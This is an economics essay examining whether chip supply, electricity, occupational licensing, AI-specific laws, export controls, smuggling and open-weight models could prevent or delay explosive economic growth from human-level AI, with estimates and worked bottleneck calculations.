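The case for limiting the stock of chips depends on how many digital workers the chips could support. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million on tasks its models could already do. Epoch AI divided its estimate of OpenAI's output, about 19 trillion tokens a day, by the number of tokens that equal a person's day of work. At human thinking speed, a day's work is about 240,000 tokens, which would give 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day of human work on a set of software tasks, which would give 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million.

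OpenAI was then running its models on computing power equal to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so q is about 15 workers per chip. The world now has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. The table shows what these chips could do if they were all used only to run models, alongside an estimate of actual use.

| Basis of the estimate | Digital workers worldwide |
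|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central figure for OpenAI | 290 million |
| Epoch AI's 90% range | 17 million to 12.5 billion |
| Half an hour on an H100 does an hour of expert work | 170 million |
| Computing power of the human brain | 4 million |
| What customers were paying for in early 2026 | 6.8 million |

The half-hour figure comes from caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* and covers only tasks that models already solve. The brain figure scales up a second Epoch AI calculation, which gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) made the last estimate partly by dividing AI companies' revenue by the price of a month's digital work.

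Adding 290 million digital workers who could do any job would increase the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion by 8%. If labour earns 60% of income and other capital stays fixed, output would rise once, by about 5%. Output would rise 2.5-fold at the top of Epoch AI's range and 0.3% at the bottom. On the central estimate, even with human-level software, explosive growth would require many more chips than exist today, or far more work from each one.

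This supports the case for limiting chips, but efficiency gains weaken that limit too. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The next table shows how long the number of digital workers would take to grow from 290 million to 3.5 billion, the number of human workers.

| Yearly rise in workers per chip | If the number of chips doubles each year | If the number of chips is frozen |
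|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 years | Never |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 3 times | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 times | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 13 times | 9 months | 1 year |

If efficiency rises threefold a year or faster, freezing the stock of chips would cause a delay of less than a year. With efficiency tripling each year, a government would have to shut down two thirds of the remaining chips annually to keep the number of digital workers constant. It would also have to measure computing power rather than count chips, or owners would replace old chips with faster ones.

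However, the larger gains in the table may not apply. The sixfold figure is for training models, not running them. The 13-fold figure tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper, and customers usually move to newer models, which may use more computing for each task. A freeze would also slow efficiency gains, because experiments would compete with customers for the same chips. Once those gains ran out, the stock of chips would limit the number of digital workers for as long as the freeze lasted.

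### Data centres and the electricity grid

Today's limits on hardware are mostly local and usually meant to protect power supplies, water and household bills. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to halt large data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order stops new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The halt lasts up to a year, as ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported.

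By then fourteen state legislatures had bills to restrict data centres, but counties and towns had imposed most of the restrictions in force. Maine's legislators approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Some other countries acted sooner. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began approving a limited number in 2022. Ireland's grid operator all but stopped connecting new ones around Dublin, though the regulator later allowed connections for those that provide their own power.

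New York's order is too small to affect world growth. It halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is about 1% of a year's capital spending on AI, and developers can build in other states. They can also still build data centres in New York below the order's 50-megawatt threshold. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a data centre just under the threshold could hold about 36,000 of them. At 15 workers per chip, that is about half a million digital workers.

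Waiting for a grid connection can delay a project longer than the moratorium. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the biggest new ones might wait up to seven years. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before the grid could supply enough power.

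Electricity would become a much tighter limit if efficiency stopped improving. With today's chips and models, matching the human workforce would take about 240 million H100s and 340 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the world's average electricity use. The effect on growth would depend on how the grid limited new projects. A fixed seven-year wait for a grid connection would only postpone growth. But if power companies could connect only 20 million more chips each year, a stock of 20 million would double in the first year and grow by only 10% in the tenth.

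## Laws that keep tasks in human hands

A country with all the chips and electricity it wanted could still forbid AI to treat patients, argue in court or fly passengers. Many such rules already exist. Hammond and some other critics of the prediction of explosive growth think these rules could prevent it with few or no new laws about AI.

### The argument from existing rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made this case in a 2021 written debate with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. Christiano expected AI to double world output within four years before any AI could double it within one. Yudkowsky answered that governments already refuse easy ways to get much richer. Open borders and looser building rules could double world output, but laws block both, and an AI that built houses would run into the same laws. Flawless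 machine translation would not remove the many barriers to trade and migration that have little to do with language. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner.

The argument assumes that rules, rather than a lack of ability, hold back much of the growth that is already possible, and that lawmakers do not repeal rules merely because repeal would make people richer. Yudkowsky applied the argument only to AI that still needs permission to act. He thought an AI strong enough to ignore the rules would end the world before its effects showed up in GDP.

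The vaccine example is better evidence that laws could delay explosive growth than that they could block it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing, approval and manufacturing took up nearly all of those eleven months, as Yudkowsky said, but most earlier vaccines had needed many years.

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay from 2023, went through the economy one sector at a time. A technology can raise total productivity much only if it helps the big sectors, and Dourado doubted that AI would help four of them:

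- In housing, land-use rules are the biggest cause of high costs in major cities. The internet did not even break the hold of estate agents, who still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes.
- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline or transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- In transport, the Biden administration opposed cutting the crew of a cargo train by even one person, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years.
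- In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry.

Dourado expected AI to transform the media, where no one needs a permit, but the media account for only about 2% of world output. Dourado argued that stagnation would continue however good AI became, unless people did the political work of changing the rules in larger sectors. Dourado admitted to a poor record with such forecasts, having decided as a teenager in 1998 that online video would never work, but maintained that it would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

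Dourado's four sectors (housing and construction, energy, transport and health) made up about 28% of the American economy in 2023, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). If their output never grew again and AI did unlimited amounts of everything else, then under the bottleneck formula total output could rise at most 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or 1.7-fold at 0.3. Over ten years that is growth of 14% or 6% a year, and over thirty years 4% or 2%. The four sectors could therefore keep growth below the explosive range, but they could keep it near today's rate only if AI spread slowly or the rest of the economy depended on them very heavily.

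Assuming that all four stay frozen is also too pessimistic. Dourado notes that digital tools already help energy companies find oil and gas and design turbines. A quarter of the 28% is the rental value of homes that people own and live in, which requires hardly any work. Rules also change. In June 2025, for example, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

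A lightly regulated industry might also grow until the sectors closed to AI mattered less. Computers and electronics are only 1.1% of American GDP. If their output grew by 30% a year at steady prices while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, they would add more to growth than the rest within about ten years. But prices might not hold steady, because goods that become very plentiful usually become cheap.

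### Clancy's list and Besiroglu's replies

In June 2023 the innovation economist Matt Clancy debated the question with Tamay Besiroglu, whose paper with Erdil came out later that year. In *The Great Inflection*, they defined explosive growth as about 20% a year for at least a decade, a lower threshold than 30%. Assuming AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

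Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", many of them regulatory, to slow the rate at which AI took over tasks. New buildings need planning permission and environmental assessments, new drugs need clinical trials, and autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation regulator. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, engineers, architects, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy assumed that governments would eventually update these rules, but slowly, through ordinary democratic politics. By then, the sectors where AI helps least might have grown to a large share of the economy.

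Besiroglu agreed that regulation would probably keep AI out of some services, including medicine and law, and had arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic engineering. But AI could raise output by orders of magnitude, which no earlier restricted technology had offered, so people would have a far stronger incentive to remove or evade the rules. Besiroglu also thought AI could weaken democracy. If human labour lost most of its value and machines could suppress protests, the people who profited from AI might end up writing the rules.

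Besiroglu argued that researchers could compensate for slow experiments by running many in parallel, designing each to yield more information, and replacing some with simulations. For example, engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once rather than one a year. This would be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it.

Clancy replied that no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but several together might. The bottleneck formula supports this. If the elasticity is 0.5 and workers cannot move between tasks, a rule that reserves 3% of the economy for human workers lets output rise at most 33-fold, and ten such rules in different sectors lower that limit to 3.3-fold.

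Rules that cover the same work are harder to remove, though they do not add up in this way. A hospital that wants to replace a specialist with AI may have to deal with licensing, product approval, liability and a union contract, and removing one leaves the other three. If each had an even chance of being removed within a decade, independently of the rest, the chance of all four being removed would be about 6%.

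Clancy also objected that Besiroglu's political argument assumed its conclusion. AI can create huge incentives to repeal the rules only if it is already very productive, and the obstacles might prevent it from becoming so. This objection is less serious because the rules leave much of the economy open to AI. In the 2021 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman gave Yudkowsky a list of sectors where companies could already use AI on a large scale: manufacturing, farming, warehouses, shops, restaurants, software, finance and sales. The industries that roughly match his list (manufacturing, farming, wholesale and retail trade, information, finance, hotels and restaurants) made up about 40% of American GDP in 2023.

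Shulman thought that AI in the open sectors could more than double GDP. With unlimited AI in that 40% and none elsewhere, the formula gives a 2.8-fold rise if displaced workers can move into the remaining work, but only a 1.7-fold rise if they cannot. Voters and governments would see either gain before any rules were repealed.

### What each kind of rule forbids

An occupational licence is a government's permission to practise a profession. It restricts who may offer a service but usually leaves the holder free to choose their tools. AI generally cannot hold a licence, so it cannot open a medical practice, but a doctor can use it for as much of the work as professional standards allow. Shulman expected licence holders to apply the AI's advice mechanically and serve many more clients.

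A sign-off rule lets AI do the work but requires a person to approve the result. In August 2026, California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 903, which would require a licensed professional to validate AI advice in mental health treatment (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). How much such a rule limits output depends on how long each approval takes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each could instead approve 200 treatment plans at two minutes each.

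Product approval tends to delay AI rather than reserve work for people, because it applies to the product, and an approved AI product may not need a professional. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without needing a specialist to interpret them.

Drug trials are more restrictive because each new drug needs its own trials and patients. AI could propose a thousand drugs in the time it now takes to propose one, but hospitals could not test them all. Besiroglu's parallel experiments would make the shortage of patients worse. Choosing better candidates would help more, because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. An AI that chose perfectly could give patients about ten times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. After that, the number of trials would limit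 progress again.

Liability law can discourage the use of AI without banning it, by making someone pay for the harm it causes. If an AI saved a hospital $100 a case but caused one $1 million injury in every 10,000 cases, paying for the injuries would cancel the savings. Human doctors also injure patients, and hospitals insure against it, so an AI that made no more mistakes than people should cost no more to insure. But one flaw in a widely used model could injure thousands of patients at once, a risk that insurers dislike. If AI came to make clearly fewer mistakes than doctors, liability could instead favour its use, because a hospital that refused to use it might be negligent.

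Union contracts can ban AI or robots from a workplace, but they bind only the employers who signed them, and only until they expire. The dockworkers' contract for American ports on the East and Gulf coasts bans fully automated cargo handling until 2030. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so such contracts cover little of the economy. Port contracts have a wider effect because many other firms depend on ports.

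### Rules for AI in 2025 and 2026

American states moved fastest on therapy. Illinois passed a law restricting AI therapy almost unanimously in August 2025, partly in response to reports that chatbots had given clients inaccurate or harmful advice, according to the lawyers Silverboard and Santana (2025). The law bans using AI to provide mental health care and make therapeutic decisions, according to the state regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). Licensed therapists may still use AI for administration and other support. The law also exempts peer support and religious counselling, as the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) points out.

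Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. That count was published two weeks earlier by the maker of an app, and it excluded any law whose official text Moen could not read.

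Other states have restricted what chatbots may claim to be. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that laws on companion chatbots commonly prohibit misleading claims about licensed professional services. They also cover disclosure, the safety of minors and users in crisis. Three of the twelve laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under existing law for practising medicine without a licence, because some of its chatbots posed as psychiatrists. Ruttenberg (2026), in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, urged every state to do the same.

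Governments have also opened to AI some work that was reserved for humans. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the system can renew prescriptions on its own. A bill introduced in Congress a year earlier would let AI prescribe drugs wherever a state authorised it and the federal regulator approved the system. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator in England authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work, and the client must approve each step.

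Driverless vehicles have gone further. Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, and in 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat. No law required this, but the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for it because the vehicle contained prototype parts.

These changes affect industries of different sizes. Trucking accounts for about 0.9% of American GDP, and therapy for much less. The bans mostly cover a service that depends on trust between two people, while the exemptions cover routine work such as renewals, small debts and long motorway journeys. If that pattern continued, AI would take over most of the hours in a profession, but the law would still reserve the profession's hardest decisions for people.

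### How much work the rules cover

In 2025, 21.6% of American workers held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was much higher in health and law than in construction or transport. Multiplying each field's share of GDP by its share of licensed workers gives a rough measure of licence holders' output.

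| Field | Share of GDP, 2023 | Workers with a licence, 2025 | Share of GDP from licence holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social assistance | 8.2% | 71.3% | 5.8% |
| Education | 4.7% | 48.3% | 2.3% |
| Construction | 4.4% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.4% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| Law | 1.3% | 59.8% | 0.8% |
| Total | 22.0% | | 10.1% |

The health and education figures include public hospitals and schools. The licensed share for health is the share among practitioners such as doctors and nurses. Only a third of support staff hold licences, so the 5.8% figure is somewhat too high.

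A low estimate of the reserved share starts from the 10%. Licence holders spend much of their time on notes, scheduling, research and other work that the law lets anyone or anything do. If the law reserves half their work, the share is 5%. A high estimate counts everything in the five fields, 22%, and assumes that sign-off rules, permits and contracts reserve the work that licences don't. By coincidence, almost the same share of all workers hold a licence.

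Health care could raise the high estimate further. Americans spent 18.4% of GDP on it in 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. The 8.2% is smaller because it leaves out what hospitals and patients buy from other industries, such as drugs and equipment, though much of that spending still needs a doctor's decision. Counting all health spending as reserved would raise the high estimate to 32%, but that is too high, since AI could make the drugs and process the insurance claims.

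The next table applies the bottleneck formula to the two estimates, assuming unlimited AI in all other work. The growth rates are calculated by spreading the rise over ten years and adding ordinary growth of 3% a year.

| Workers and elasticity (σ) | Rise in output, 5% reserved | Yearly growth | Rise in output, 22% reserved | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers can move in, σ = 0.5 | 400 times | 88% | 21 times | 39% |
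| Workers can move in, σ = 0.3 | 72 times | 58% | 8.7 times | 28% |
| Workers cannot move in, σ = 0.5 | 20 times | 39% | 4.5 times | 20% |
| Workers cannot move in, σ = 0.3 | 3.6 times | 17% | 1.9 times | 10% |

On the low estimate, existing rules keep growth below 30% only in the most restrictive of the four cases, while on the high estimate they do so in three. All eight results are far above today's growth rate. Even when spread over thirty years, growth in the most restrictive case is about 5% a year. Existing American rules could therefore reduce explosive growth to fast growth, but they cover too little work to prevent acceleration unless AI also spreads very slowly.

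Licensing makes the lower rows more realistic at first, because a displaced office worker can train as a lorry driver in weeks but needs about a decade to become a doctor.

Rules that let AI do the work as long as a person signs off on it could change the results even more. In the most restrictive case, if AI prepared the work well enough for each person in a reserved task to approve ten times as much, output would rise 19-fold instead of 1.9-fold, and growth would be 38% a year over the decade. Courts could prevent much of this extra growth by holding doctors liable for mistakes they would have caught with more time.

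Some of the work reserved for humans is not a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Cosmetologists need licences in the United States, but the economy could grow without more haircuts. A shortage of teachers might hold back output less than education's 4.7% share of GDP suggests, because AI might be doing the jobs students trained for by the time they graduate. Construction has a similar share of GDP, but AI needs new data centres and power stations, so slow planning approval could hold back industries much larger than construction.

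All of these figures are for the United States. Other countries license different professions and differ in how strictly they enforce their rules, so the global share could be higher or lower.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even where no rule forbids its use. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Adoption is slowest where errors have serious consequences.

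Their evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime. Most of these systems rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none uses the methods behind modern AI. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been "predicting" what doctors already suspected.

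Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours. AlphaZero could play millions of games without its losses hurting anyone. A car company has to show that each version is reasonably safe before using it to collect more experience on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation often enforces these speed limits. But a careful hospital would test AI for years even if no regulator required it, so repealing a rule might raise output by less than the formula predicts.

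Their evidence comes from AI that made more mistakes than people, or stranger ones. If human-level AI made fewer mistakes than doctors or drivers, caution would favour using it, leaving only the rules in the way. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, similarly objects that impacts may well be gradual at first but won't necessarily stay gradual, and that AI won't necessarily resemble earlier technologies.

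There is little direct evidence that licensing slows the use of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a paper on European workplaces, notes that adoption varies widely between occupations whose tasks seem equally suited to AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, found gradual and uneven uptake, which it attributed partly to training needs and to company policies that delay or restrict use. Licensing could produce such differences, but so could cost, habit or the age of the workforce. Only 6.4% of workers in computing hold a licence, and programmers took up AI early, but they would probably have done so anyway. A better test would compare AI use in the same job between states that license it and states that do not.

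### Going around the professions

People can ask a chatbot for help without waiting for a doctor or lawyer to adopt AI, and many already do. Individuals adopted AI quickly even though hospitals were slow to. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, reported that chatbot use had grown very quickly in two years and that people increasingly asked chatbots for mental health advice. The law firm Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions* cites an April 2025 study that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers.

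The therapy bans do little to prevent this. They restrict companies that offer or advertise therapy, and a general-purpose chatbot does neither. To stop people from asking it about their troubles, a state would have to make developers detect and refuse such conversations, which would also block much harmless talk.

Using AI directly helps people much less when a professional controls access to something else they need. A chatbot can recommend a drug, but a pharmacist needs a valid prescription to dispense it. Americans may represent themselves in court with AI's help, but companies in federal court must have a lawyer. A homeowner can ask AI to design an extension, but the city may still require an engineer's seal on the plans. Chatbots cannot perform surgery or rewire a house, and insurers do not pay for treatment patients devise themselves.

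The economic gain from free advice is small in any case. Doctors' offices, other health practitioners' offices, law firms and accountants produced about 4% of American GDP in 2023. If AI supplied unlimited amounts of everything they do, including surgery and court appearances, and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 4% at an elasticity of 0.5. Measured GDP might rise less, because it largely leaves out free services. A patient who replaces a $200 appointment with a free chatbot is better off, but GDP falls by $200 until someone spends the money on something else.

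Free advice would matter more once AI had transformed the rest of the economy and the professions were limiting further growth. If doctors' offices, other practitioners' offices and law firms were no longer counted as reserved work, the high estimate would fall from 22% to a little under 19%. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement of workers, output could then rise 5.3-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

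## Whether a restriction in one place can hold

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places, firms or models that the restriction does not reach. People who ask a chatbot for medical advice get round a licensing rule, and companies and governments can get round much larger restrictions by moving work abroad, buying smuggled chips or downloading a published model. Leakage is the main reason Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could block explosive growth.

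### The coordination argument

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in four steps:

1. To block explosive growth, governments would have to restrict AI across nearly the whole world and keep doing so for decades.
2. AI that could replace workers might multiply output many times over and bring a decisive military advantage, so governments would be strongly tempted to allow it.
3. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building such AI, so more and more groups could afford to.
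4. Governments would therefore have to watch more of the world's computers every year.

They conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic impact but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They don't rule out that it could, because a large and visible AI failure might scare governments into acting together. They expect coordination to be imperfect by default, as it is in nuclear arms control.

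The claims about falling costs and surveillance apply better to building AI than to using it at the scale explosive growth requires. A hidden group might train a capable model on a few thousand chips, but transforming an economy with it would take millions of chips and the power stations to run them, which nobody could hide.

### Competition between states

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Carl Shulman argued that governments would not all keep a restriction, because any country could become a regulatory haven by allowing the factories and power plants that others forbid. If the United States gave up million-dollar incomes by refusing to build, he expects the United Arab Emirates would accept the construction and multiply its own income a hundredfold. Stricter countries would then see the gains they were missing and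 loosen their rules.

Shulman puts more weight on military competition. A country whose economy grew a hundredfold could build a hundred times as many weapons, and better ones, so its rivals would need to grow too. Both pressures are weaker for a technology like nuclear power, since a country wouldn't lose a war because it lacked civilian reactors.

Other countries could punish a country that broke the restriction, but a purely financial punishment would not deter it for long. Suppose the country could grow by 30% a year instead of 2%, and sanctions immediately cut its income by a fifth. Within a year it would be as rich as if it had obeyed. If the sanctions halved its income, it would catch up in less than three years. To deter it, the other countries would have to stop its growth by withholding something that growth required.

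Fear of falling behind can also encourage a deal. Shulman thinks each great power would dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others, so an agreement could leave them all better off. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that people might want more safety as they got richer, and that better technology could help countries monitor one another. Shulman accepted that the great powers might slow down significantly, but doubted that they would restrict growth severely. He had in mind an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. Doubling every year is growth of 100% a year, more than three times the explosive threshold.

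### If a fifth of the world stays open

Suppose that countries producing a fifth of the world's output allow AI and grow by 30% a year, while the rest restrict it and grow by 2%. If s is the open countries' share of world output, then

world growth = 2% + 28% × s

At first the open countries' share of world output, s, is 20%, so the world economy grows by 7.6%. The share rises every year because the open countries grow faster. It reaches half in less than six years. World growth passes 20% after about eight years and then approaches 30% without reaching it. If the open countries grew by 40% a year, world growth would pass 30% in less than eight years.

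| Share of world output that stays open | World growth at the start | Passes 10% after | Passes 20% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about the size of the UAE) | 2.1% | 18 years | 24 years |
| 5% | 3.4% | 8 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 7.6% | 2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 16% | At once | 2 years |

Taken literally, this supports the claim that a restriction must cover nearly the whole world. To keep world growth under 5% in the thirtieth year, it could leave out only about 0.008% of the world economy, or about $10 billion of output a year, which is less than Iceland's.

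But no economy that small could grow by 30% a year for thirty years on its own. Its output would have to rise 2,600-fold, and it would run out of land, electricity and materials long before then. The example also values all goods at constant prices. If the open countries sold huge quantities of cheap products abroad, the value of their output would rise more slowly than the quantity.

### What the open countries would need from the others

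The bottleneck formula roughly estimates how much the closed countries could hold back the open ones. Suppose that imports make up a tenth of what the open economies use, and that the closed countries refuse to sell more than they do today. With unlimited AI in everything else, the open countries' output could rise at most tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5, or 2.7-fold at 0.3. If they grew 30% a year, they would reach the first limit in about nine years and the second in less than four.

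If the open countries began with a fifth of the world economy and the closed countries' economies did not grow, world output would rise 2.8-fold in the first case and by about a third in the second. The closed countries would have turned a lasting rise in the growth rate into a one-time increase in output.

How long that limit lasted would depend on how quickly the open countries could replace the imports. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, but other countries have the ore and could build refineries within several years. Digital engineers might speed this up. A large group of countries could sell most of its output within the group, so losing foreign customers would matter less to it than to a single small haven.

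### Where the chips are

Advanced chips are the import that an open country would find hardest to replace. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for its most advanced chip-printing machines. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

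The chips are also concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, of where the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022.

| | Share of world output | Share of AI computing power since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 26% | 72% |
| China | About 17% | About 10% |
| Everyone else | About 57% | About 18% |

Whether a restriction would hold depends heavily on which countries join it. If only the United States stayed out and its economy grew by 30% a year, world growth would pass 20% in about seven years. The other countries could prevent this only by cutting off America's supply of new chips, which would require Taiwan to join them.

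China would have more trouble if it stayed open while the United States and its allies refused to sell it chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of the country's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

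China has enough electricity, but Huawei makes too few chips and they are too slow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce. Memory is the main constraint. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

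DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make twice that many of these chips this year, but 160,000 of them would have only about as much computing power as the Horinger site.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has computing power equal to about 2.7 million H100s, including smuggled chips and capacity rented from Western companies. At 15 digital workers per H100, that is about 40 million workers, or 5% of China's human workforce. If human-level software existed today and China used all of this computing power to run it, the result would be a one-time increase in output of about 3%.

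An embargo would not keep the number that low forever. If Huawei doubled its output every year from 2026, China's digital workers would outnumber its human workers by about 2031, or by 2028 if the number of digital workers per chip also tripled each year. The memory shortage could push both dates back, but an embargo alone looks more like a delay of several years than a block. It also encourages the target country to build its own industry. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power since the United States tightened its export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

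A small haven would be in a weaker position than China. Shulman's example, the United Arab Emirates, makes no advanced chips, so it could become a haven only if someone sold it some. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, a haven would need American chips and American permission to buy them.

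### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have already evaded export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines evidence of chips disappearing from legitimate suppliers with evidence of dealers selling them in China. Its 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

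American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Trade statistics also suggest a smuggling route through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

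On 3 December 2026, senators of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

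Smuggling on this scale can help a country train competitive models, but it cannot support explosive growth. The smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and could run about 10 million digital workers. The controls did badly at denying China advanced AI, but they still kept most of the world's computing power out of the country.

Human-level AI would make smuggling chips far more profitable. Shulman pointed out that an H100 chip cost about $30,000, which a professional paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. A chip that could do that professional's work day and night would earn back its price in less than two weeks. Smugglers now charge up to about twice the manufacturer's price, but buyers could then afford to pay many times as much.

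Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Renting could undermine a worldwide restriction in the same way. A firm in a country that restricted digital workers could send its accounting, design and software work to digital workers in a country that allowed them, without any chip crossing a border. Unless the first country controlled trade in services as well as hardware, its own firms would help pay for the second country's growth.

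### Models that anyone can download

Export controls on chips do not stop people from copying a model. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer cannot take it back. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

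Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well models do useful work.

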